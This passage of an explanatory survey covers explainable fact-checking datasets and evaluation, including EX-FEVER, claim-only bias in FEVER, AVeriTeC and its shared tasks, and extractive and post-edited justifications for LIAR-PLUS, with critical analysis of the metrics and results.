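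In one example, according to the page for "Bohemian Rhapsody", Freddie Mercury wrote the song for Queen's 1975 album *A Night at the Opera*. The album's own page gives its release date, 21 November 1975. To write a supported claim, the worker replaces the album's name with a description from its page, "their 1975 music album that was released on 21 November 1975". Anyone checking the claim has to identify the album before looking up the date. Under the annotation rules, the justification for a supported claim has one sentence per page, containing only what the claim requires, so here one sentence names the album and another gives its release date.

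For the refuted version, the worker changes November to December. The justification again names the album and gives the correct date, but ends with "not 21 December 1975" to identify the error.

Workers produced "not enough information" claims in two ways. For all the two-page claims and about half of the three-page ones, they wrote a claim that the pages do not cover. For example, one claim is that Louise Simonson won an award for Outstanding Achievement in Comic Arts, and its justification is that no information shows this. For the other three-page claims, they kept the supported claim word for word and removed one of its pages. The justification then summarises the remaining pages and identifies what is missing. However, the removed page is still on Wikipedia, so a system that searches the whole site can find it, correctly conclude that the claim is supported, and be marked wrong.

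### Results on EX-FEVER

The baseline system writes its explanation before choosing a label. It first finds candidate pages by word matching and ranks them with one of two neural models. A BERT-based model scores each page against the claim, whereas MDR chooses one page and uses it to refine the search for the next. MDR had the better exact-match score for retrieval (43.3% against 32.4%), but the BERT-based model more often had the right pages in its top 30 (74.0% against 68.6%). BART, a text-generation model, then turns the top five pages into an explanation. A classifier predicts the label from the claim and this explanation, using either BERT or GEAR, which links pieces of evidence in a graph.

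| Retrieval model | ROUGE-1 of explanation | ROUGE-2 of explanation | Label accuracy, BERT | Label accuracy, GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | 54.9 | 41.3 | 73.3% | 58.9% |
| BERT-based | 46.9 | 32.8 | 67.7% | 54.7% |

BERT's accuracy rose to 99.3% when the researchers trained and tested it on the workers' justifications instead of BART's explanations. They took this as a sign of the justifications' quality. But the justifications follow a different pattern for each label, so a classifier could predict the label from phrases such as "there is no information" or "not 21 December 1975" without checking any facts. Camburu and colleagues likewise found that a network given only the justification from e-SNLI recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

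A BERT classifier trained on BART's explanations reached only 76.9% when given the workers' justifications at test time. It may have learned to rely less on the explanation and more on the claim.

The researchers also trained a classifier on HOVER, an earlier multi-page dataset with only two labels, and tested it on EX-FEVER with refuted and not enough information merged into "not supported". It scored 45.4%, whereas always answering "not supported" would have scored about 67%. Given the workers' justifications, it scored 33.8%, about what it would get by answering "supported" nearly every time. The researchers read the 45.4% score as a sign that older data does not prepare a model for this task, but a classifier biased toward one label could produce both scores, however hard the claims are.

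The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 1,000 claims. It labelled 45.8% correctly from the claim alone, 47.9% when also given the right pages, and 58.7% when given three worked examples as well. Accuracy rose to 64.9% when it only wrote a plan for checking the claim and a smaller model, Flan-T5, carried out the steps. This was still below the trained BERT classifier's 73.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

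With three examples, GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations reached a ROUGE-1 of 60.0, above BART's 54.9. The researchers concluded that the model was better at explaining than at predicting labels. The comparison with BART is uneven, because GPT-3.5-turbo seems to have worked from the right pages while BART had to use retrieved ones. A ROUGE-1 of 60 is also weak evidence of good explanations when four labels in ten are wrong, because the score measures only word overlap. In the "Bohemian Rhapsody" example, the justifications for the supported and refuted claims can be identical except for the last four words.

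### Guessing the label from the claim

Negations in FEVER's artificial claims often predict the label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, without evidence. It reached 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and was only about 8 points behind NSMN, a leading system that used evidence. In the training set, refuted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to".

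BERT's result might instead have come from facts it learned in training, since its training text included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler network. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so general knowledge was probably not the main reason for BERT's result.

Evidence does help a strong classifier. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the language model RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. However, a model can use evidence for some claims and telltale phrases for others. To make such phrases useless, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. They started with the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and the Wikipedia sentence supporting it, then wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence that both call Roth American. Pairing each claim with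 each evidence sentence gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones. Every phrase in a claim therefore appears equally often with both labels, so a model that sees only the claim would score 50%.

They did this for 239 original pairs, producing 956. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new ones, and NSMN's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Some of the invented evidence contradicts facts that a pretrained model may have learned, which may also explain part of the drop.

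This bias can make a good explanation misleading, as with the imagined classifier that rejected Johnson's oil-spill claim because of the word "last". Schuster and colleagues mention the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A classifier that labels it refuted because of the words "failed to" is now right, and a generator can support the label by citing her win. Before July 2019, the same classifier would have wrongly given the claim the same label.

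Camburu and colleagues found that such shortcuts are much less useful for writing explanations. On 100 SNLI test pairs, a network given only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, but a similar network produced only about 7 correct explanations. A correct explanation is therefore reasonable evidence that the system used the premise to write it. The label could still have come from a shortcut, even in EX-FEVER's baseline, where the classifier receives the claim along with the explanation.

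Researchers have tried to correct the bias during training. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims in which a phrase usually associated with one label occurs with another. This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered it on ordinary claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a second model that receives only the claim, so that the main model learns less from examples whose label can be predicted from the claim alone. Its best method gained 9.8 points, reaching 66.3% according to the comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020). That was about 18 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary claims.

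Later datasets changed the claims or the evidence instead. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes VitaminC as using pairs of similarly worded evidence passages, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. A model that reads only the claim cannot tell the two cases apart. However, VitaminC has no written justifications.

EX-FEVER's workers were told to prefer changing names, dates and comparisons, and to use negation only when necessary, which helps keep a claim's wording from revealing its label. The claims that draw on three pages, one of which is missing, also help, since their wording is identical to that of supported claims. But a replaced name can also be a clue if it makes the claim improbable. The main experiments do not include a classifier trained only on EX-FEVER's claims, which would have measured how much bias remains. GPT-3.5-turbo's 45.8%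 does not measure this, because that model was not trained on the dataset's claims and so could not learn their patterns.

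## AVeriTeC: justifications written from questions and answers

Unlike EX-FEVER, whose workers wrote their own claims, AVeriTeC uses claims that people had really made. Paid annotators wrote the justifications from evidence on the web, without seeing the fact-checking article. In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) present the dataset as fixing three faults in earlier datasets of real claims.

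### Unclear claims and missing evidence

Some claims can't be understood without the article they came from. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" is about Nigeria, because a Nigerian presidential candidate said it, but a system that receives only the sentence lacks that context. Other claims have evidence too weak to justify the label, or evidence that appeared after the claim was made. If a claim from January is paired with a web page from March, a fact-checker may have published the answer by then.

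Glockner and colleagues had documented both problems with evidence in 2022, and their study of how journalists refute claims helps explain why the two occur together. They examined 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had judged false or mostly false, and set aside 25 that software comparing texts could not check, such as those about manipulated images. The fact-checkers had relied mainly on evidence that contradicted the claim itself for only 20 of the other 75. For 49, they had traced the claim to its source and shown that the source was not credible or did not support it. They rejected five claims because no trusted evidence supported them, and relied on expert statements for the remaining one.

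One false claim was that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures. The protest was real, but it was about gas extraction. A news report on the gas protest refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both concern the same event, and the report's text does not establish this. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a system would have to know that the claim was false before it could recognise the report as relevant. Once a fact-checker publishes the connection, the web contains a direct refutation, so a dataset that includes later pages makes such claims look much easier to check than they were.

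AVeriTeC records who made each claim, so annotators and systems can include questions about where the claim came from. Its evidence may not include the claimant's source.

### One claim, up to five phases

Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and discarded 537 duplicates and 802 that were dead or behind a paywall. Annotators from Appen, the company that also supplied EX-FEVER's workers, processed the rest in phases, and no annotator saw the same claim twice. The guidelines include the example "Biden lead disappears in NV, AZ, GA, PA on 11 November 2020".

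1. An annotator reads the fact-checking article, extracts the claim and adds any context that a stranger would need, such as a name or a country. The annotator also records the speaker, publisher, date and location.
2. Another annotator reads the article and turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers. The Biden claim has four questions, one for each state, asking which media organisations project that he will win there. The answers list nine organisations for Nevada, the same nine for Pennsylvania, two for Arizona and none for Georgia. This annotator also chooses a verdict.
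3. A third annotator sees the claim and the question-answer pairs, but not the article. From these alone, the annotator chooses a verdict and writes the justification. For the Biden claim, the verdict is "refuted", and the justification is that many media organisations believe he will win Nevada, Arizona and Pennsylvania, so his lead has not disappeared.

A claim enters the dataset if its verdicts from phases 2 and 3 match. Otherwise, new annotators repeat the question writing (phase 4) and the blind check (phase 5). If the verdicts still don't match, the claim is removed. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed this second round.

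Answers must cite a web page other than the fact-checking article itself. Annotators usually cite a page that the article links to; otherwise, they use a search tool that shows only pages from before the claim's date. The date limit is approximate, because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong and annotators who could not date a claim used the article's date instead. In the development set, about 6% of answers still come from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

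Because the justification's author does not see the article, they cannot copy the journalist's verdict cues, as happened in LIAR-PLUS, or rely on a fact that only the journalist knew. But any gap in the questions carries over into the justification. The justification for the Biden claim leaves out Georgia, where no organisation had projected a winner, and treats a projected win as a current lead. The blind check shows only that a second person reached the same verdict from the evidence, not that the verdict follows from it.

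Justification writers may also use common sense. If the claim is that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows 33% by 31 January, they can argue that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Most justifications are much shorter than those in LIAR-PLUS, and the average is 21 tokens (words or parts of words). For the claim that North Korea blew up the office used for talks with the South, the whole justification is "The building used was indeed destroyed."

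### What the dataset contains

AVeriTeC has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with about 2.6 questions per claim. The claims are split in date order into a training set of 3,068, a development set of 500 and a test set of 1,000. Extractive answers make up 53% of all answers.

The labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last covers both disagreement between sources and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. One claim with this label is American politician Morgan Griffith's statement in November 2020 that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the annotated answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

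Journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check, so 62% of the test claims are refuted. The two rarest labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", each account for about 6%.

To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators repeat the question-and-answer phase for 100 claims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.619 by free-marginal kappa and 0.503 by Fleiss' kappa. Both statistics correct for the agreement expected by chance, but they estimate it differently. Free-marginal kappa assumes that random annotators would use all four labels equally often and so agree 25% of the time. A value of 0.619 therefore means that the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it takes into account that most claims are refuted, which makes chance agreement more likely.

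### Scoring the evidence

A system earns credit for its label and its generated explanation only if its evidence is good enough. FEVER could test for this by checking whether a system had returned the right Wikipedia sentences. On the open web, different pages can give the same fact in different words, so AVeriTeC compares the system's question-answer pairs with the annotators' using METEOR, the word-overlap score that gives some credit for synonyms:

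u(Ŷ, Y) = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y) · X(ŷ, y)

Here Y is the set of reference pairs, |Y| is their number, Ŷ is the set of generated pairs, and f is the METEOR score between a generated pair and a reference pair. X is 1 if the two are matched and 0 otherwise, and each pair can have at most one match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matches with the highest total score.

Suppose a claim has two reference pairs and a system generates three, with these METEOR scores:

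| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated A | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Generated B | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Generated C | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Matching A with reference 1 gives the highest single score, 0.36, but leaves at best 0.06 for reference 2, so the average is (0.36 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.21. Matching A with reference 2 and B with reference 1 gives (0.30 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.29, the highest possible average and therefore the final score. C has no match, but this does not lower the score, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not want to penalize extra questions. They do, however, ignore everything after the tenth pair. Asking too few questions does lower the score, since a system that generated only A would get 0.36 / 2 = 0.18.

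### The 0.25 cutoff

If the evidence score for a claim is below 0.25, the label and the generated explanation both score zero. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims with both a correct label and sufficient evidence. In the example, the evidence passes at 0.29 but would have failed at 0.21.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose 0.25 after examining human annotations and the baseline's output. They judged that borderline evidence had to contain all the important information to pass, with some room for paraphrase. But when they compared the two sets of human annotations for the same 100 claims, the average score was 0.22, which would fail the test. The average for the questions alone was 0.28.

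The annotators often reached the same verdict from different sources, or worded equivalent questions differently. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might ask where the country ranks and find that it came ninth out of 53 African countries in 2016. Another might ask how much the average person drinks and find 7.1 litres. Both questions can help check the claim, but the two question-answer pairs share few words. A generated explanation can therefore score zero just because the system used different questions or sources from the annotator's.

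### The baseline

Two earlier datasets, QABriefs and ClaimDecomp, had also broken claims into questions. AVeriTeC's baseline generates questions both to search for evidence and to present it:

1. BLOOM, a language model with 7 billion parameters, writes search questions after reading those for the ten most similar training claims. Its prompt begins "Outrageously", followed by the speaker and the claim, because a hostile tone produced questions that were better for debunking.
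2. Google searches for the claim and these questions, again limited to pages from before the claim's date.
3. A word-matching method selects 100 sentences, and BLOOM writes a question that each sentence answers. A BERT classifier keeps the three best pairs.
4. Another BERT classifier marks each pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither. A fixed rule turns these marks into a label. If some pairs support the claim and others refute it, for example, the label is conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.
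5. BART, the text-generation model that EX-FEVER's baseline also used, writes an explanation from the claim and the evidence.

BART does not receive the label. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried adding it and found no improvement, a result that matters for faithfulness.

The table compares the baseline with three alternatives at the 0.25 cutoff. The first does not search and answers every question with "No answer could be found". The second receives the annotators' question-answer pairs, called gold evidence. The third uses GPT-3.5-turbo to generate evidence without searching.

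| System | Questions | Questions and answers | Label | Explanation (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Baseline | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gold evidence | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The baseline's explanations score 0.07 with retrieved evidence and 0.28 with gold evidence. The score reflects both the quality of the writing and the success of the search, so the explanations written from retrieved evidence were not necessarily four times worse. The average would also be 0.07 if only a quarter of the claims passed the cutoff, each with an explanation scoring 0.28, and the rest scored zero.

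Even a score of 0.28 is a weak measure of quality. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested two other generators on gold evidence, and one of them, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, scored only 0.25. Yet when they read its explanations for 20 claims, they found them very good. Vicuna lost points because its explanations were long, averaging 36 tokens against the references' 21.

The label score with gold evidence is also low, at 0.49. The results table lists this figure as accuracy, but elsewhere the paper gives it as macro F1. If it is accuracy, always answering "refuted" would have scored higher, at 62%. The low score is partly due to the fixed rule. The classifier often marked a question-answer pair that only added context as refuting the claim, and the rule then labelled a supported claim as conflicting. Even with gold evidence, only 10% of the baseline's "conflicting" labels were correct.

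Search was the larger obstacle. Of 20 claims from the development set, Google searches for the claim and the generated questions returned useful evidence for nine. With the annotators' questions, they would have returned useful evidence for 16.

The metric also cannot show whether an answer matches the page it cites. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens as supported, but its evidence was a nonexistent statement by the US Department of Agriculture. The real evidence required several answers and a calculation.

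### The 2024 competition

In 2024 the dataset's creators and others ran a shared task, a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same hidden data. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 entries, 18 of which beat an updated baseline that scored 0.11. The winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 0.63 using GPT-4o to write questions, answer them and choose the label. HUMANE came second with 0.57, using models whose weights anyone can download. Teams did not have to submit a justification, so the improvement is only in evidence and labels.

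The organisers added 1,215 newer test claims and supplied an average of 955 documents per claim, so that teams did not have to pay for a search engine. They had found many of these documents by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, and they included the annotators' own sources. A system checking a new claim would have no such help. An error in date formats also let in pages published after the claim, including fact-checking articles, for some of the newer claims. The effect seems to have been small, since TUDA_MAI scored 0.64 on the newer claims and 0.61 on the original 1,000, which the error did not affect.

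The evidence was usually grounded in its sources. For each of the four best systems, the organisers checked by hand 20 answers that an NLI model had not found to be entailed by their documents. The documents supported all 20 answers from TUDA_MAI, 19 from HUMANE, 17 from CTU AIC and 12 from Dunamu-ml.

The evidence metric did much worse. Members of the competing teams rated 278 samples of evidence for how much of the reference they covered and how relevant they were. These ratings had almost no correlation with the METEOR-based scores (0.005 for coverage and 0.008 for relevance). One sample contradicted the reference by giving different numbers, but the metric scored it highly because its wording was similar. Another received top marks from the human rater but a low score from the metric because its length and wording differed from the reference. Systems could also raise their scores by repeating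 questions. When the organisers added two copies of each question to the baseline's output, its evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point.

### Ev2R and the 2025 competition

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, proposed a replacement that compares facts instead of words. A large language model splits the generated and reference evidence into separate facts, then judges whether each fact on one side has support on the other. Precision is the share of generated facts that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the generated evidence supports. Ev2R combines their F1 with a second measure, p:

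Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × p

The value p is the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct label, given the claim and the generated evidence. Suppose the reference for the Biden claim contains four facts, one per state. A system returns five facts, three of which match the reference facts for three states. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. If p is 0.9, Ev2R is 0.78.

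Akhtar and colleagues included p to give credit for valid evidence that differs from the reference. In the South African example, "7.1 litres" does not support "ninth out of 53", so F1 is zero, but a high classifier score for the evidence can still raise the total.

The 2025 shared task used only the recall part of Ev2R, with a cutoff of 0.5. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, justify the change with the same South African example. But with recall alone, an answer in litres still receives no credit when the reference gives a ranking. The new metric handles differences in wording better but largely fails to solve the problem of alternative evidence.

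It did agree better with human ratings. On 198 samples, the correlation was 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance, though the organisers caution that the sample was small.

The 2025 rules also required teams to use downloadable models on a single graphics processor, at no more than a minute per claim on average. Seven teams took part, and CTU AIC won with 0.33, using Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The fall from 0.63 the year before is not a decline in ability, because the metric, the claims and the permitted models had all changed. The winning team's paper, Ullrich and Drchal (2025), *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, lists scores under both metrics for the baseline and six of the teams:

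| System | METEOR-based score | Ev2R-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| CTU AIC | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Under the old metric, the baseline would have won and CTU AIC would have come fifth. Rankings from 2023 and 2024 are therefore not very reliable where the scores are close.

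The results still depended heavily on the document collection. The searches used to build it found complete evidence for 19 of 20 development claims, while the original baseline's searches had done so for nine. There was also a newer kind of leakage, which restricting searches by date does not prevent. The test claims dated from 2024, but Qwen3's training data probably extended to March 2025, so it may have included the fact-checking articles.

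The 2025 baseline generates an explanation with its label, but the organisers again did not score justifications. They evaluated only the questions, the answers and the label.

### Justifications return in 2026

The 2026 competition moved to claims that combine text and images. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that HUMANE won with a score of 0.55, against 0.11 for the baseline. These scores are not comparable with those for text-only claims, because the dataset is different and the evidence cutoff is 0.3.

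Systems had to submit justifications this time, and the organisers compared them with the annotators' using a version of Ev2R. HUMANE's justifications scored 0.56 and the baseline's 0.13. The runner-up, ADA-AGGR, almost equalled HUMANE on the main score, at 0.54, but scored only 0.43 for its justifications. Good evidence and correct labels therefore don't guarantee a justification that covers the same reasons as the annotator's, though some of the difference may come from HUMANE's better evidence.

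In the 2026 study, Cao and colleagues compared the evidence scores with human judgement, but not the justification scores. The evidence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.31 for coverage and 0.32 for relevance, while pairs of human raters correlated at 0.50 and 0.53. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation for coverage was just 0.06. HUMANE had submitted only text, which people often thought was enough, whereas some of the references also included images.

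## Building explanations from selected sentences

AVeriTeC's annotators wrote their own justifications, but the first system to generate explanations for verdicts selected existing sentences from fact-checking articles. Atanasova and colleagues gave it PolitiFact's article on a claim, without the closing summary, and trained it to pick four sentences that could replace that summary. They used LIAR-PLUS, in which articles average 39 sentences and justifications average four.

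### Making the training targets

A model that learns to select sentences needs examples of good selections. LIAR-PLUS has none, because journalists mostly reword their findings when they sum up. Atanasova and colleagues therefore used a program to choose the four sentences from each article with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 against its justification. The program chose greedily, taking the best option at each step without revisiting earlier choices, so a better set of four may exist. They called the chosen sentences oracles because finding them requires the justification, which is not available for a new claim.

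PolitiFact rated false a claim that the Milwaukee County bus system has "among the highest fares in the nation". According to the justification, the $2.25 cash fare was not at the top of a national comparison in which fares reached $4, and regular riders with a Smart Card paid $1.75, which made the system "about on par with average costs". The oracle sentences include the claim, the Smart Card fare, the fact that nine cities charged more than $2.25, and the highest fare, which was $4 in Nashville. They contain all the important numbers, but the reader has to work out that Milwaukee is about average.

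Repeating the claim is an easy way to raise a ROUGE-2 score, because justifications usually repeat it too. In the Milwaukee example, a sentence repeating the claim took one of the four places.

### Scoring sentences and sharing information

The selector uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A marker precedes each sentence, and DistilBERT turns the marker into a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the sentence in context. A small network converts this vector into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the sentence is to be an oracle. The four highest-scoring sentences become the explanation. DistilBERT can read only 512 tokens at once, so Atanasova and colleagues fed it each article in overlapping windows of 300 tokens, up to a total of 1,200.

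A second DistilBERT model predicts one of LIAR's six labels from the claim and the article. The joint model does both jobs, and a "cross-stitch" layer lets each task borrow from the other:

h̃_E = α_EE × h_E + α_EF × h_F

h̃_F = α_FE × h_E + α_FF × h_F

h_E is the vector for the explanation task, h_F is the vector for the label task, and the versions with a tilde are the mixtures the model passes on. The model learns the α values during training. If α_FE is 0.3, the label task adds 30% of the explanation vector to its own. If α_EF and α_FE are both zero, neither task uses the other's vector, but both still depend on the same DistilBERT. The full model has two vectors per task, one intended for that task alone and one for shared information, which it combines using further learned weights.

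Training reduces a weighted sum of the two tasks' errors:

total loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × label loss

The label task's small weight offsets its naturally larger loss. Guessing among six equally common labels gives a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. Giving every sentence a 4 in 39 chance of being an oracle sentence gives a loss of about 0.33 per sentence. The best weights, which Atanasova and colleagues found by trial and error, change these losses to 0.18 and 0.30, putting them on roughly the same scale.

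### Results on LIAR-PLUS

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences of the article | 28.11 | 6.96 | 24.38 |
| Joint model | 35.13 | 12.90 | 30.93 |
| Selector trained alone | 35.70 | 13.51 | 31.58 |
| Oracle sentences | 43.57 | 22.23 | 39.26 |

Joint training made the explanations slightly less like the journalists' but raised macro F1 for the labels from 0.313 to 0.323. With 1,255 test claims, that one-point gain is roughly a dozen more correct labels, and another training run could plausibly reverse it. Yang and colleagues later retrained both versions on unverified reports instead of fact-checking articles. Joint training raised macro F1 from 0.444 to 0.451 on RAWFC, a dataset of claims from Snopes, but lowered it from 0.265 to 0.152 on LIAR-RAW.

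Atanasova and colleagues also trained label classifiers on other inputs. Macro F1 was 0.300 with the oracle sentences and 0.443 with the journalist's justification. The justification may be more useful because it weighs the facts, or because it contains verdict cues that LIAR-PLUS's word filter missed. The whole article scored 0.313, slightly higher than the oracle sentences, so the sentences that most resemble a justification seem to omit something a classifier can use. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the joint model's ROUGE scores were lower for the same reason, since learning to predict labels may have led it to select sentences that matter for the verdict but share fewer words with the justification.

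### Two tests with human readers

For 40 claims, three annotators ranked the journalist's justification and the two models' explanations from first to third, with ties allowed, without knowing which was which. The table shows average ranks, so lower is better. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Criterion | Journalist | Selector alone | Joint model | Alpha |
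|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of important points | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| No redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| No contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

The annotators preferred the joint model's explanations on coverage and overall, despite their lower ROUGE scores. Agreement between annotators was far below the 0.67 that Atanasova and colleagues cite as the usual minimum, but all three favoured the joint model on coverage and two favoured it overall.

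One published example shows how ROUGE can favour the worse explanation. Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, and PolitiFact rated the claim half-true. The LIAR-PLUS justification is nearly useless, because it contains only the claim and a question about how Rubio did on his numbers. The selector trained alone also repeats the claim, and scores well because this matches the justification. The joint model's explanation is much more informative, because it includes the fact that 699,924 trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled. However, a reader would probably conclude from it that the claim was true rather than half-true.

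In the second test, annotators read a claim with one explanation and had to infer whether the claim was true or false, or answer that the explanation was insufficient. Two annotators judged each explanation.

| Outcome | Journalist | Selector alone | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct label | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both chose the same wrong label | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Both found the explanation insufficient | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
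| They disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

The joint model again did better than the selector alone, but the percentages are consistent with 80 explanations per model, which would make the difference only 24 correct versus 19. Even the journalists' justifications led both readers to the correct label less than half the time. When readers chose from all six labels, the share fell to 20.8% for the journalists' justifications, 16.3% for the joint model and 13.8% for the selector alone.

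Atanasova and colleagues compared the readers' answers with PolitiFact's label rather than the label their own model predicted. An explanation could therefore do well in this test while contradicting the model's verdict. Neither test measures whether joint training makes an explanation faithful.

### Selecting sentences without training

The selector learned from more than 10,000 claims with justifications. Kazemi, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2020), in *Biased TextRank*, presented a method that needs no such training. It builds on TextRank, an algorithm from 2004 that ranks a sentence highly if it resembles other highly ranked sentences. Biased TextRank also favours sentences that resemble the claim:

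score(i) = 0.15 × bias(i) + 0.85 × Σ [w(j,i) / W(j)] × score(j)

The bias is the sentence's similarity to the claim. In ordinary TextRank it is the same for every sentence. The sum covers every sentence j that is similar enough to sentence i, w(j,i) is their similarity, and W(j) is the total of j's similarities, so each sentence divides its score among its neighbours. Suppose two sentences each receive 0.80 from their neighbours and have biases of 0.9 and 0.3. Their scores are 0.815 and 0.725, so the one more similar to the claim ranks higher. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle, then takes the top four sentences.

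On LIAR-PLUS, Biased TextRank reached a ROUGE-2 of 10.39, compared with 7.42 for ordinary TextRank and 13.51 for Atanasova and colleagues' trained selector. Biased TextRank takes about 1.6 seconds to process a document of roughly 1,000 sentences.

Kazemi, Li and colleagues (2021) compared Biased TextRank with GPT-2, a language model that wrote new explanations, in *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News*. GPT-2's ROUGE-2 was 5.78, lower than the score for copying the first four sentences. Their Biased TextRank scores are identical to those from 2020, although they describe extracting five sentences instead of four, so they may have carried the old scores over. The two methods were closer on reviews of health journalism. GPT-2's explanations overlapped slightly more with the reviewers' written explanations, with a ROUGE-1 of 20.0 against 19.4. But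 a classifier that used the explanations to predict whether a story met a quality criterion, such as discussing costs, was right 65.7% of the time with Biased TextRank and 64.4% with GPT-2.

One claim in LIAR-PLUS is that nearly half of Oregon's children are poor. Biased TextRank favors sentences similar to the claim, so its explanation begins by repeating the claim itself. It then quotes the report behind the claim, which classes nearly half as "either poor or low-income", defines low income, and ends with the government's figure of about a quarter. This explains the error clearly but omits the experts' view, included in PolitiFact's summary, that low-income families also struggle to meet basic needs. GPT-2's explanation is muddled, describing the share as both "not half yet" and "actually closer to half".

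Russo and colleagues found that first selecting sentences by their relevance to the claim improves the summaries that another model writes from them.

### Editing the selected sentences

Like FEVER's evidence sentences, sentences copied from a fact-checking article can be hard to follow out of context. In *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) tried to make the copied sentences easier to follow without training a model on pairs of rough and polished texts.

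Their program starts with six selected sentences for LIAR-PLUS or five for PUBHEALTH. At each of 220 steps, it randomly chooses to insert a word, delete a phrase or move one, and scores the result:

score = fluency^1.5 × preserved meaning × brevity^1.4 × names^0.95

The fluency score is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the text. The score for preserved meaning combines the similarity of keywords with the similarity of the whole explanation before and after editing. The last factor counts names of people, places and organisations, which often hold the key facts. Because the program multiplies the factors, a very low value for one can give an edit a low overall score even if it does well on the others.

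The program accepts an insertion only if it raises the score by more than 10%. It accepts a deletion that lowers the score by less than 3% and a move that lowers it by less than 6%, so it can pass through slightly worse versions to reach better ones. A grammar checker then corrects the result, and Pegasus, a summarisation model, paraphrases it.

Editing made the text easier to read. The average Flesch score, where higher means easier, rose from 58.8 to 66.3 for LIAR-PLUS and from 48.6 to 61.4 for PUBHEALTH. ROUGE-2 fell from 12.36 to 11.25 for LIAR-PLUS and from 12.42 to 9.56 for PUBHEALTH, though some fall is inevitable with paraphrasing.

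Human readers were divided. Two annotators for each dataset compared the original and edited explanations of 40 claims. For PUBHEALTH, both preferred the edited version overall, in 62.5% and 67.5% of cases. For LIAR-PLUS, both more often preferred the unedited sentences overall, and the edited version won on coverage in none of the cases for one annotator and 5% for the other. (The table labels the overall ratings "Fluency", repeating the name of the row above, but they are evidently the missing overall scores.)

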